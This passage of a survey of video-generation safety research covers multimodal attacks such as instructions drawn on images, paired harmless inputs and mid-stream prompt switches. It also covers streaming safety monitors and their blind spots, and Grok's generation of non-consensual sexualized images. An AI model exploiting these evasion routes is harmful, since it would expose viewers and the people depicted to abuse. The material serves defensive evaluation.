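Some starting images are harmful by themselves, and an image classifier has a reasonable chance of catching them. Others contain written words, arrows or sketches that the model follows as instructions, so the prompt can stay vague. An image and a prompt can also each be harmless alone but produce a harmful video together. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of two presidential candidates with a request to make them hug. A filter would probably pass both inputs,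 but the result is a convincing video of something that never happened.

### Reading the image and the prompt together

*ConceptGuard* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that classifies the image and prompt together before generation and changes both if it detects a risk.

CLIP turns the image and the prompt into one vector each, and attention layers let each vector draw on the other. A small gating network then decides how much each should count:

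$$h=W\,[\,\omega_{\text{img}}\,h_{\text{img}}\,;\;\omega_{\text{txt}}\,h_{\text{txt}}\,],\qquad \omega_{\text{img}}+\omega_{\text{txt}}=1$$

The brackets join the two weighted vectors, and the matrix $W$ merges them into one. For a violent picture with a cheerful prompt, the network can put most of the weight on the picture. ConceptGuard scores $h$ against 200 unsafe concepts covering sexual content, violence, hate and illegal activity. If the highest score is above a threshold, it suppresses the concepts it found.

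Suppression removes the unsafe part of selected tokens, as SAFREE does, except that the detector picks the concepts for each request. With $P$ as the projection onto the 15 highest-scoring concepts, ConceptGuard alters a token $t_i$ when

$$\lVert (I-P)\,t_i\rVert < 0.98\times\text{the mean of the same quantity for the other tokens}$$

It uses the altered tokens for only the first 13 denoising steps. It also uses an image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, to remove the highest-scoring concept from the starting image.

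To train the detector, Ma, Cai and colleagues built ConceptRisk, a dataset of 8,000 examples, 40 for each concept. The language model Grok-3 wrote the unsafe prompts and harmless versions of them, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 made the images. The researchers held back a tenth of the dataset for testing. For a second test, they added images to 695 prompts from T2VSafetyBench in three combinations, which gave 2,085 cases. The table shows accuracy on both tests. "Separate checks" means a text detector and an image score, either of which can flag the request.

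| Test | ConceptGuard | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptRisk, all cases | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.919 |
| ConceptRisk, unsafe image with harmless prompt | 0.944 | 0.837 | 0.773 |
| T2VSafetyBench with images, all cases | 0.960 | 0.882 | 0.837 |
| T2VSafetyBench with images, unsafe image with harmless prompt | 0.949 | 0.759 | 0.791 |

Ma, Cai and colleagues do not report a separate false-positive rate, but their results put an upper limit on it. A checker that received only the text scored exactly 0.500 on unsafe images with harmless prompts, which suggests that half of the cases were harmless. On a balanced test, the miss rate and the false-positive rate add up to twice the error rate, so the false-positive rate can't exceed that total. For ConceptGuard on ConceptRisk, the limit is 4.8% overall and 11.2% for unsafe images with harmless prompts. However, the harmless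 cases were easy because Grok-3 was instructed to make them "very positive, wholesome".

A bigger gap in the test is that every unsafe case included an unsafe image, an unsafe prompt or both. Harmless images with harmless prompts appeared only as examples of safe input, and training lowered their risk scores. ConceptGuard may therefore have learned to pass requests like the one with the two candidates, where the harm comes only from the combination.

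In a test of 100 unsafe requests on an image-to-video version of CogVideoX, suppression reduced the share of clips that Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged unsafe from 90% to 10%. SAFREE, which changes only the text, left 80% unsafe, and editing only the image left 62%. In one example, the edited first frame was safe, but the prompt still described the harmful action, which appeared later in the clip.

Correct detection explains much, but not all, of this improvement. When the researchers suppressed randomly chosen concepts instead, the unsafe share still fell to between 60% and 68%. Disturbing an unsafe request in almost any way seems to make the clip safer, perhaps partly because the generator no longer follows the request.

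They did not test suppression on harmless pairs. A pair that scores below the threshold goes through unchanged, but a user whose harmless request causes a false alarm would get a clip that starts from an altered version of their photograph. Image-to-video models may be especially sensitive to this kind of intervention, since steering with REINS also reduced their visual quality most.

### Instructions drawn on the image

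A filmmaker can draw an arrow on a picture to show where a car should go, but an attacker can use the same kind of mark to direct a harmful action that isn't in the prompt. Banning arrows would take a useful tool away from everyone else.

*VPA-Guard* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 452 such attacks. In 367, the image contains emojis, a rough sketch, or marks that indicate movement, pose or camera work. The other 85 supply a first and a last frame, and the model has to generate the harmful event in between.

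Their defense, VPA-Guard, stores 42 example attacks with an explanation of how each one works. When a request arrives, it encodes the image and text and finds the most similar stored attacks. It adds their explanations to the prompt, with an instruction to refuse if the image and text together imply harm and to carry out routine edits. The video service then decides whether to refuse. This requires no access to the model's internals, but the service has to be able to understand the instruction and refuse, which a video model with only a text encoder probably couldn't do.

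If an attack succeeds and a checker flags the clip, a vision-language model writes an explanation of the attack and adds it to the store. VPA-Guard can therefore adapt to a new kind of attack, but only after that attack has succeeded at least once.

The team tested four commercial models. The first two columns show results without and with VPA-Guard:

| Model | Attack success rate | Harmfulness score | Harmless requests refused with VPA-Guard |
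|---|---|---|---|
| Hailuo 2.3 | 81.2% → 44.9% | 5.63 → 1.32 | 13.3% |
| Kling 2.6 | 99.6% → 61.2% | 7.18 → 2.83 | 8.9% |
| Veo 3.1 | 74.8% → 42.2% | 4.79 → 1.02 | 15.6% |
| Wan 2.7 | 100% → 50.2% | 7.30 → 1.63 | 13.3% |

The abstract's 44.2% reduction in attack success rate is relative, and the average drop is about 39 percentage points. The total for Wan may be a misprint, since its results for the separate kinds of attack imply a total of about 58%.

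Neither measure gives the share of clips that are unsafe, and both give little credit to a service that answers a harmful request with a safe clip. The attack success rate appears to count every request that the service did not refuse. Without the defense, the clips the models produced averaged about 2.4 on a scale where 1 is safe, 2 is borderline and 3 is moderately harmful, so many "successful" attacks must have produced fairly harmless video. If the inputs had an average harm rating above 3, the harmfulness score gives any resulting clip at least five points before weighting, even if it is safe, while a refusal gets none.

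VPA-Guard worked best against emojis, reducing the success rate by an average of 61% in relative terms. Against camera instructions the reduction was only 7%, and on Veo these attacks succeeded slightly more often with the defense than without it. A mark indicating a zoom probably looks much the same in a harmless request as in a harmful one, so stored examples may not help much. The results may somewhat overstate the defense's effectiveness, because Sun and colleagues chose the 42 stored attacks to cover every attack format and type of harm in the benchmark, and some may also be test cases.

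The test used only 45 harmless requests, so the average refusal rate of 12.8% means about six refusals per model. The paper gives no refusal rate without VPA-Guard, so it is hard to tell how many of these refusals the defense caused. None of the 45 requests included both a first and a last frame, although animators have ordinary reasons to supply both.

### Pairs that are harmless separately

SafeGen-Bench covers the case that ConceptGuard's tests left out, in which an ordinary picture and an ordinary prompt together produce a harmful clip. Many of its 392 picture-prompt pairs are of this kind. Its ten categories are self-harm, privacy, illegal activity, celebrities and politics, violence, copyright, hate, misinformation, sexual content and animal cruelty.

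Ma, Liu and colleagues tested three open-weight models and two commercial ones, all now several generations old. GPT-4o gave each clip an unsafety score, and another model scored quality, mainly by how well the clip matched its prompt. Both scores are out of 100.

| Model | Access | Unsafety, all categories | Unsafety, celebrities and politics | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2VGen-XL | Open-weight | 31.0 | 27.4 | 50.1 |
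| CogVideoX | Open-weight | 44.5 | 51.1 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.2 | Open-weight | 33.6 | 22.4 | 63.2 |
| Runway Gen-3 Turbo | Commercial | 17.1 | 10.3 | 46.9 |
| Kling 1.0 | Commercial | 24.7 | 21.2 | 59.8 |

The commercial models were safer on average, partly because their services rejected some of the requests. The researchers describe a trade-off between safety and quality, since Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest scores for both unsafety and quality, and CogVideoX had the highest. Part of this trade-off comes from how they measured quality. When a prompt leads to harm, a model that follows it well gets high scores for both quality and unsafety, while a model that fails to animate the action looks safe. The trade-off isn't strict, because Kling was both safer and higher in quality than I2VGen-XL.

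They then tried two guardrails, Llama Guard on the prompts and LLaVA-Guard on the images. In seven of the ten categories, the guardrails failed to block about 80% of cases. Llama Guard caught 35% of the self-harm prompts and none of the misinformation prompts. When the self-harm prompts were reworded using two different methods, it caught only 9% and 13%. Rewording usually made the clips less harmful, because these video models followed the new prompts poorly. Newer models follow prompts much better, so this accidental protection has probably shrunk.

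A guardrail that checks only one input can't detect harm that comes from the combination. ConceptGuard checks both, and running it on these pairs would be a good test of whether it learned in training to pass them.

### When the harm depends on permission

A clip of a woman dancing in a swimsuit is harmless if she agreed to it, but not if a stranger made it from her holiday photo. The two clips can be identical, so a classifier can't tell them apart from the frames alone. None of ConceptGuard's 200 concepts covers using a real person's face without permission.

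In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, a feature for altering images and video, and users began asking it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images in eight days, including 23,000 of children, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports that Canada's privacy commissioner cited news estimates of about 1.8 million and declined to settle on a number.

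Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined 50,041 public conversations in which Grok generated an image, all from February and March 2026, after the first wave. In 1,526 of them, or about 3%, a user asked for a sexualized image of a real person and got one. The study covers still images, but the same decision arises when a user uploads a photograph to an image-to-video service.

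Only 42% of these cases involved removing clothes or adding nudity, so a nudity detector would miss many of the results. Users also changed outfits, poses and camera angles, and three quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of edit. Fontana and colleagues argue that a safeguard has to consider the whole conversation, because each small change may look innocent alone. Suspending accounts after a few violations is a simpler measure that could prevent many cases without better image classifiers. Of the 839 users involved, 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active users accounted for 20%.

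The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found in June that xAI had launched the tool without proper safeguards and that xAI and X had broken privacy law. The companies promised quarterly reports and yearly outside audits. Grok is still available, and in November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns both companies, alleging that Grok can still make such images. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

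### Lists of faces and checks for minors

A service can protect public figures by comparing the face in a starting image with a list of their faces. A network turns each face into a vector, and the service blocks the request if the vector is close enough to one on the list. But long lists produce false matches. If one comparison in a million gave a false match and the list had 100,000 faces, almost 10% of unlisted people would match someone on it.

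Private people aren't on the list. Fontana and colleagues classified 22.7% of the targets as private individuals. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a Tennessee lawsuit in which the source images for one teenager were yearbook and homecoming photos. A service would need face data on practically everyone to recognize people like her, which would itself be a serious privacy problem. Even then, a match would identify her without showing whether she had agreed.

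Deciding who counts as public is also hard. Two annotators in the Grok study often disagreed, especially about whether someone was a private individual or a content creator. Their kappa was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so the 22.7% is only a rough estimate.

Minors need a separate check, because a sexual image of a child is unacceptable even with permission. Estimating age from a face is unreliable near 18, since a 17-year-old can look 20. A service could refuse to sexualize anyone who looks younger than 25, but this would still depend on estimated age and would block many adults.

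A service that refused to sexualize any photograph of a real person wouldn't have to estimate the person's age or identity. It would also block people who want such pictures of themselves, but they seem to be a small minority. The user claimed to be the person in the picture in only 57 of the 1,526 Grok cases, although a prompt's wording is weak evidence of identity. The service would still have to distinguish real people from invented ones, which the annotators sometimes found difficult. The rule also wouldn't cover the video of the two candidates, because it isn't sexual.

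### Asking for permission

A service can also refuse to animate any real person's face unless that person has enrolled. This protects private people without listing them, because the service refuses any face it doesn't recognize. OpenAI's video app Sora had a feature that could support such a rule. Users uploaded a "cameo", a short video of themselves, and Sora used it to generate videos of them, according to *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026).

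In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora to free computing power and staff for other work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The company closed the app and website on April 26 and scheduled the API to close on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

Enrollment requires the service to verify that the person enrolling is the person in the video, and the service still has to notice when someone uploads a photo of a person who never enrolled. *LPM 1.0* (2026), which presents a model that animates characters from reference images, avoids the issue in its demonstrations by using only synthetic faces. For real use, it recommends different levels of access, a declared purpose and regular audits, which leave the service relying partly on what users tell it.

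Permission also has limits that a single yes or no doesn't record. Someone who agrees to appear in a friend's dance video hasn't agreed to appear in an advertisement. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026) cites an argument by Pistilli and Trevelin that consent given at one moment cannot cover open-ended future outputs. It also notes that none of the earlier likeness and consent studies it reviews measured how deployed models respond to records of permission. Without such measurements, nobody can tell how often these controls would stop an impostor or turn away someone who had agreed.

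## Tests on video that is streamed while it is generated

Some generators now show each part of a video as soon as it is ready, while the model is still working on the next part. A check on the finished clip can't protect users of these generators from harmful content, because they have already watched it by the time the check finds it.

### Generating a video in chunks

Ordinary Wan models finish all the frames of a clip at once. In *Self Forcing*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) retrained the smaller Wan 2.1 model to generate a clip's frames in order. Their generator, Self-Forcing, splits the 21 latent frames of a five-second clip into seven chunks of three. Each chunk starts as noise, takes four denoising steps, and can attend only to itself and earlier chunks.

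After the fourth step, the network runs once more on the clean chunk and saves the keys and values that its attention layers compute. Later chunks use this store, the key-value cache, as their record of what has happened so far. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) writes the two operations for chunk $i$ roughly as

$$\hat x_i=G(z_i;\,C_{<i},\,c),\qquad C_i=G^{KV}(\hat x_i;\,C_{<i},\,c)$$

where $z_i$ is the noise, $c$ the prompt, $C_{<i}$ the cache from earlier chunks, and $C_i$ the new entry. For long videos, Self-Forcing drops the oldest entries so that the cache stays the same size.

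The decoder turns the first chunk into 9 frames and each later chunk into 12, or three quarters of a second of video. On one data-center graphics card, the first frames appeared after 0.69 seconds and the rest followed at 17 frames per second, slightly faster than the playback rate of 16. The original Wan model took 103 seconds to show its first frames. The LongLive model (*LongLive*, 2025) starts from the same Wan model and reaches 20.7 frames per second. Its users can type new prompts while the video is running.

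### Why a safe prompt doesn't repair the stream

If a check finds harm in the fourth chunk, a service could switch to a safe prompt and let the video continue. But the model generates later chunks using a cache whose entries depend on the prompt and picture at the time they were written. According to *LongLive*, a model that keeps its whole cache after a switch often fails to follow the new prompt or follows it late. Emptying the cache makes the model follow the new prompt but causes an abrupt jump in the picture. LongLive instead recomputes the cache from the recent frames and the new prompt. This removes traces of the old prompt but preserves the picture by design, which doesn't help if the picture itself is harmful.

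Cao and colleagues, who introduced the cascade described earlier, tried to repair harmful streams by withholding each chunk their detector flagged and generating it again from the same noise. Without a defense, viewers saw an average of 46.25 harmful frames per unsafe stream. Steering the hidden state away from harm reduced this only to 40.74, switching to a safe prompt to 36.51, and doing both while rewriting the recent cache to 36.03. Stopping the stream when the same detector flagged a chunk reduced the average to 6.09.

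Steering lowered the detector's average score for the regenerated chunks from 9.26 to −5.21, and in 88% of 359 attempts the score dropped back below the alarm threshold. The steering direction came from the same hidden states that the detector used, so steering could bring a chunk's score below the threshold without removing the harm from the picture. Tests of steering therefore have to examine the frames. When Cao and colleagues added a check of the frames before releasing each regenerated chunk, 25.09 harmful frames remained, still far more than with stopping.

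### Exposure

Attack success rate treats a stream that a service stops after half a second of violence the same as one that it never stops. Cao and colleagues measure exposure instead, the number of harmful frames a viewer has seen before a guard stops the stream. For a stream of $N$ chunks,

$$E=\sum_{t=\nu}^{\min(T-1,\,N)} m_t$$

Here $\nu$ is the first harmful chunk, $m_t$ is the number of harmful frames in chunk $t$, and $T$ is the chunk at which the guard stops the stream, or $N+1$ if it never does. The sum ends at $T-1$ because the guard withholds chunk $T$. Exposure is therefore zero if the guard stops the stream at or before the first harmful chunk.

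The average of 46.25 harmful frames includes unsafe requests that produced no harm. Of the 374 unsafe requests, 292 led to at least one harmful chunk, and viewers of those streams would have seen an average of about 59 harmful frames out of 81. In the median stream, every chunk after the first harmful one was also harmful.

A guard could bring exposure to zero by stopping every stream, so reports of exposure also need to include the share of harmless streams that the guard stops.

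### A small screen and a stronger verifier

The cascade's lightweight screen takes the hidden state at layer 10 of 30 during the last denoising step, averages it into one vector for each of the chunk's three latent frames, and passes the vectors through a two-layer transformer. It has 2.4 million parameters and takes 1.8 milliseconds per chunk. A linear classifier separated harmful chunks from harmless ones better using the hidden state (AUC 0.86) than using the finished latent (AUC 0.75).

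The screen scores each chunk before the decoder turns it into frames. If the screen flags a chunk, the service holds its frames until the verifier, a video-language model, has examined them together. The stream continues if the verifier clears the chunk and stops otherwise.

The following trace uses invented scores and a threshold of 2. A man walks across a bridge in the first three chunks and starts climbing over the railing in the fourth.

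| Chunk | Frames | Harmful frames | Screen's score | Verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | −3.1 | Not called | Shown |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 2.4 | Clears it | Shown |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 0.8 | Not called | Shown |
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 1.6 | Not called | Shown |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 4.9 | Blocks it | Withheld; stream stops |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | — | — | Never generated |
| 7 | 12 | 12 | — | — | Never generated |

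Harm starts at chunk 4 and the stream stops at chunk 5, so $\nu=4$, $T=5$ and the exposure is 7 frames. With no defense, or with a check on the finished clip, the exposure would be $7+12+12+12=43$ frames. The verifier scored 24 frames, from chunks 2 and 5. A threshold of 1.5 would also have sent chunk 4 to the verifier, and if the verifier had blocked it, the exposure would have been zero.

At chunk 2, the verifier lets a harmless video continue after the screen flags it. If the screen could stop streams by itself, it would have ended the video there, and a user who wanted only a scene of a walk across a bridge would have lost 72 of 81 frames.

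Cao and colleagues also tried adding up scores over time, so that several mildly suspicious chunks could together trigger an alarm. For a screen used alone under a strict limit on false alarms, this reduced exposure from 18.82 frames to 11.61. It did not help the cascade, probably because the cascade's threshold was already low enough for the first harmful chunk to exceed it.

### What the calibration guarantees

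An operator can set the threshold by conformal calibration, a method that requires no assumptions about how the scores are distributed. The operator runs $n$ harmless streams, records the highest score that each one reaches, and sorts these values from lowest to highest. To let at most a share $\alpha$ of harmless streams trigger a check, the operator uses the value in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

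With 112 streams and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 108th-lowest of the streams' highest scores. If a new harmless stream comes from the same source as the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 113 ranks. Five of those ranks are above the threshold, so the stream triggers a check with probability $5/113$, or 4.4%.

The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration streams, and the rate for a particular set can exceed the nominal one. In one test with a nominal rate of 1%, 3.5% of new harmless streams triggered a check. With 112 calibration streams, the 1% threshold is the highest score in the set, so a single unusual stream determines it.

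The guarantee doesn't limit exposure, because calibration uses no harmful streams. A screen that assigned random scores would have the same guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of checks per stream. At a nominal rate of 20%, the average harmless stream needed 0.37 checks, but at least one needed a check on all seven chunks. An operator would have to recalibrate for longer streams, which have more chances to cross the threshold, and for a service whose harmless videos look different from the calibration set.

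### Results on 599 streams

The main test used Self-Forcing with 374 unsafe and 225 harmless requests. For the cascade, Cao and colleagues set the threshold so that the verifier would score about five frames per harmless stream. They chose the threshold on one half of the streams and measured results on the other, then swapped the halves.

| Defense | Exposure per unsafe stream | Harmless streams stopped | Frames scored per harmless stream |
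|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Image checker, 2 frames per second | 12.10 | 0.9% | 11.0 |
| Image checker, every frame | 9.36 | 1.3% | 80.3 |
| Screen alone | 6.61 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8% | 80.1 |
| Video model on randomly chosen chunks | 37.20 | 0.9% | 4.8 |
| Cascade with image checker as verifier | 8.26 | 1.3% | 5.1 |
| Cascade with video model as verifier | 2.35 | 0.4% | 5.3 |

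The cascade scored one-fifteenth as many harmless frames as the video model did when checking everything, but viewers saw 1.44 more harmful frames per unsafe stream. Raising the budget to about 40 frames removed that difference and took half the computation of checking everything. The differences in the third column are too small to interpret, since a single stopped stream accounts for 0.4%.

The random allocation scores as many frames as the cascade only on harmless streams. On unsafe streams, the cascade scored 21.7 frames and the random allocation 4.3, because the screen raised more alarms there. When random checking scored about as many frames of unsafe streams as the cascade, it left an exposure of 7.69, but it also scored 40.3 frames of each harmless stream. Matching the number of frames scored on harmless streams is the fairer comparison for a service with mostly harmless traffic,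 but it makes the screen's contribution look larger than matching the number scored on unsafe streams would.

The image checker's exposure was 9.36 partly because it inspected each chunk after the viewer had received it. When Cao and colleagues made it hold each chunk until it had finished checking, exposure fell to 7.27, still much worse than the video model's. The image checker was also slower, taking 2.5 seconds per chunk compared with 0.32 for the video model, because it runs several classifiers on every frame.

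A service could avoid training a screen by checking only the opening of every stream. Using the video model to check the first three chunks left an average exposure of 4.51 frames. But harmful content can easily get past a fixed schedule like this by starting after the check. Exposure was 3.16 frames for violence that started immediately and 32.34 for violence that came later, compared with 1.04 and 3.71 frames under the cascade.

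The video model's results are probably too favorable, because the same model supplied one of the five signals that the automatic judge used to label harm. To test this, Cao and colleagues relabeled every chunk with SafeWatch. At SafeWatch's own threshold, exposure was 28.84 with no defense, 21.92 with random checks and 0.66 with the cascade. When they lowered the threshold so that SafeWatch flagged harmless chunks as often as their judge did, exposure was 61.29, 52.70 and 9.85. The cascade's advantage over random checks is therefore well supported, and people who labeled a sample of the streams produced the same ranking, but the 2.35 figure is much less certain.

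### Harm that lasts longer than a chunk

Among requests for a harmful sequence of actions, the cascade reduced exposure from 13.95 frames to 3.27. For harm visible in a single frame, it reduced exposure from 54.22 frames to 2.12. With a larger budget, at which the verifier scored 20 frames per harmless stream, exposure for sequences fell to 0.82 frames.

These numbers cover only sequences that look harmful within a single chunk. The verifier and the automatic judge each assess three quarters of a second at a time. If the man takes three seconds to climb the railing, each chunk may show only a small, ordinary movement. The verifier could clear every chunk, and the judge would count no exposure. The screen has some information about earlier chunks because the hidden state draws on the cache, but it can only trigger a check. An obvious improvement to test would be giving the verifier the previous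 few chunks along with the new one.

### Longer streams and other generators

A stream of seven chunks is short. NVIDIA's *self forcing*, a guide to running the generator, uses seven chunks for a quick demonstration and 60 by default. At 60 chunks, the video would be about 45 seconds long.

Cao and colleagues also tested 380 streams of 21 chunks, or about 16 seconds:

| Defense | Exposure | Frames scored per harmless stream |
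|---|---|---|
| None | 134.01 | 0 |
| Image checker, every frame | 18.85 | 238.1 |
| Video model on every chunk | 2.09 | 243.9 |
| Cascade, same budget as before | 8.78 | 6.7 |
| Cascade, larger budget | 3.76 | 19.7 |

Random checks at the smaller budget left an exposure of 116.49. The gap between random checks and the cascade was about three times as large as on short streams, which the paper presents as evidence that the screen becomes more valuable over time. Most of the increase is because the longer streams had about three times as much harm to prevent. As a share of undefended exposure, the gap grew only from 75% to 80%. With the larger budget, the cascade stopped one of 236 harmless streams.

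The screen also worked on LongLive, whose streams it had not been trained on. Exposure was 50.99 with no defense, 41.71 with random checks and 0.60 with the video model checking every chunk. The cascade reduced exposure to 2.40 with its original screen and threshold, but it scored 6.4 frames per harmless stream instead of the intended five. Adjusting the threshold to score fewer frames raised exposure to 4.23. Retraining the screen on LongLive gave 3.57, too small an improvement to be sure of.

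Self-Forcing and LongLive both descend from the same Wan model with 1.3 billion parameters, so this transfer is a fairly easy test. *SANA-Streaming* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a different design. Most of its layers compress the past into a memory of fixed size instead of storing keys and values for each chunk. It edits incoming video at 24 frames per second on a single consumer graphics card, and live broadcasting is one intended use. A screen trained on Wan's hidden states could not be used on this system unchanged, and nobody has reported whether a retrained one would work as well.

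### When the request changes midway

A service that checks only the first prompt will miss a harmful one that the user types ten seconds later. The service can also filter each new prompt, but the filter has the weaknesses described earlier. To test the cascade, Cao and colleagues switched the prompt at the second or third chunk of 360 streams. The new prompt was harmless in 120 streams and unsafe in the other 240.

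With no defense, viewers saw 10.93 harmful frames per unsafe switch. The cascade reduced this only to 6.63, compared with 9.66 for random checks and 1.48 for running the video model on every chunk. Running the image checker at two frames per second reduced it to 4.02, but scored about twice as many frames as the cascade. The cascade reduced exposure much more for violence, from 16.10 to 6.87, than for pornography, from 16.73 to 12.96.

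The verifier could recognize the harm, so the screen caused the failure. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the cache, which still holds the harmless opening, so the frames change before the hidden state does. The screen's average score rose by 2.44 after an unsafe switch, compared with 0.14 after a harmless one, but the rise was often too small to trigger a check. The screen was also trained on streams with a single prompt, which may have contributed to the failure. Rebuilding the cache at each switch, as LongLive does, might make the hidden state change sooner. Until someone tests such remedies, a service could run the verifier on every chunk for a few seconds after each new prompt.

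The screen also did worse on requests that never name the harm. Exposure was 7.91 with no defense, 6.18 with random checks and 3.26 with the cascade, but only 2.08 with the image checker at two frames per second. Much of this harm was visible in single frames. Retraining the screen on half of these streams reduced the cascade's exposure on the other half from 3.89 to about 2.7, so more varied training examples seem to help.

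### Keeping up with playback

At the main budget, the cascade called the verifier an average of 0.44 times per harmless seven-chunk stream, which added an average of 0.14 seconds to the whole stream. Each chunk took 1.87 seconds to generate on the researchers' graphics cards, so a 0.32-second check made little difference.

The time a check takes matters more when generation runs at full speed. At 17 frames per second, Self-Forcing needs about 0.71 seconds to generate a chunk that plays for 0.75 seconds, which leaves almost no spare time. A check would freeze the picture unless the service kept a buffer of about a third of a second, and a buffer makes the video slower to respond to the user. Faster hardware would also shorten the check.

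The verifier needs 15.8 gigabytes of memory, more than the generator's 13.8, but several streams can share one copy. Checking five seconds of harmless video takes 0.14 seconds on average, so one copy could serve about 35 harmless streams at once if their requests never coincided.

### What developers disclose

Cao and colleagues searched the 71 code, configuration and documentation files in Self-Forcing's public release and found no mention of a safety check or filter. Huang and colleagues, who trained the model, had removed training prompts that a classifier gave more than a 1% chance of being sexual, threatening or otherwise toxic, but the finished model still followed unsafe requests.

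Commercial interactive systems raise the same problem. A world model generates a scene that the user can move through and produces new frames in response to each action. Google announced one, Genie 4, on October 28, 2026, initially for selected testers (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life*). Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* now lists access for some subscribers and through a programming interface. Users can add characters or events by typing prompts while the world is running, and a session lasts about a minute.

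Google DeepMind reports strict guardrails in line with its policies for other models, internal safety evaluations before the preview, and an invisible watermark, SynthID, in all video and audio. It does not explain in its announcement whether anything checks the frames during a session, how soon a check could stop one, or how often harmless sessions end early. The watermark can help people identify a recording later, but it does not reduce exposure to harmful content. Age limits can keep some viewers away. Google's *Project Genie* initially restricted the previous model, Genie 3, to adult subscribers in the United States.

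Genie 4 also generates speech and other sounds, which neither the screen nor the verifier in the streaming study checked. Users steer partly by moving around, so they can change what appears without typing anything a prompt filter could check.

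## Human ratings of unsafe video and the reliability of automatic judges

In the streaming study, a set of models judged which of the 4,193 chunks were harmful. Most of the success and safety rates given so far also come from automatic judges, because having people watch every clip is slow and expensive. These rates are only as reliable as the judges' agreement with human viewers.

### Precision, recall and κ

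Suppose an automatic judge and a panel of people label the same 100 clips. The panel can label a clip harmful, arguable or safe, while the judge can only flag it or pass it.

| | Panel: harmful | Panel: arguable | Panel: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 17 | 6 | 2 |
| Judge passes | 3 | 4 | 68 |

If arguable clips count as harmful, the judge flags 23 of the 30 harmful clips, so its recall, the share of harmful clips that it flags, is 77%. Its precision, the share of flagged clips that the panel considers harmful, is 23/25, or 92%.

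The judge and the panel agree on 91 clips. That sounds impressive, but a judge that passed everything would still agree with the panel on 70. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the panel and the judge each flagged as many clips as before but picked them at random. The panel calls 30% of the clips harmful and the judge flags 25%, so $p_e=0.30\times0.25+0.70\times0.75=0.60$ and κ is $0.31/0.40$, or about 0.78. The judge that passed everything would have a κ of 0. Fleiss' κ applies the same idea to more than two raters.

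If arguable clips count as safe instead, six of the judge's flags become false alarms and four of its misses no longer count as misses. Without any change in the verdicts, precision falls to 17/25 (68%) and recall rises to 17/20 (85%).

Some studies report only raw agreement. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o judge ten frames from each generated clip, and it agreed with human annotators 86% of the time. Averaged over seven generators, GPT-4o found harmful video for about 28% of requests. If the annotators flagged a similar share of clips, chance alone would give about 60% agreement, and κ would be roughly 0.65. The errors matter most for the safest generators, such as Amazon's Nova Reel, whose 10% harmful rate is lower than the 14% of verdicts on which GPT-4o and the annotators disagreed.

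### Human labels for training a detector

Pang and colleagues used human labels to train and test LVD, their detector for unfinished video. They ran 5,607 prompts from unsafe-prompt collections through the video generator MagicTime and kept 2,112 clips after removing duplicates and poor results. Three of the researchers then examined groups of similar clips and settled on LVD's five categories. Their agreement (Fleiss' κ) was 0.56 at first and 0.94 after they discussed the groups and revised their descriptions. The second figure therefore reflects how well they resolved their differences, not how well independent viewers would agree.

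The researchers recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. A third failed an attention check, which left 403 people who each watched 30 clips. Each clip received nearly six ratings on average and at least two. After combining the ratings with their own assessments, they kept 937 clips as unsafe. They do not report how often their own assessments changed a label or how well the participants agreed with each other.

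Only 44% of the candidate clips were labeled unsafe, even though every prompt came from an unsafe collection. A study that counts each unsafe prompt as an unsafe clip could therefore greatly overstate how much harmful video a generator produces.

The participants also used a broad idea of "unsafe". The largest category, "distorted or weird", contained 590 of the 937 clips, many of which also belonged to other categories. A twisted face may disturb a viewer without breaking any provider's rules, so LVD's accuracy partly measures how well it recognizes failed or unpleasant video.

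LVD's designers labeled the AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter clips themselves, using the MagicTime labels as a guide. They assumed that all three generators interpret unsafe prompts similarly, but noticed that AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter sometimes turned pornographic prompts into chaotic or harmless clips. LVD's results on these two generators therefore measure agreement with its designers' own labels.

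### The same frames in five forms

For *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao and colleagues tested whether people find a clip harmful because of the order of its frames. They used 61 clips that their judge had labeled harmful but the eight-frame checker had passed, along with 64 harmless controls. They made five versions of each clip and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks.

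The final sample had 110 participants, 22 for each form. Each participant saw only one form, since someone who saw the same clip twice might guess the study's purpose. Each rated 18 of the 61 clips and 15 controls from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the harm in question. A rating above 50 counted as a decision to block.

| Form | Test clips blocked | Controls blocked | κ between judge and majority of viewers |
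|---|---|---|---|
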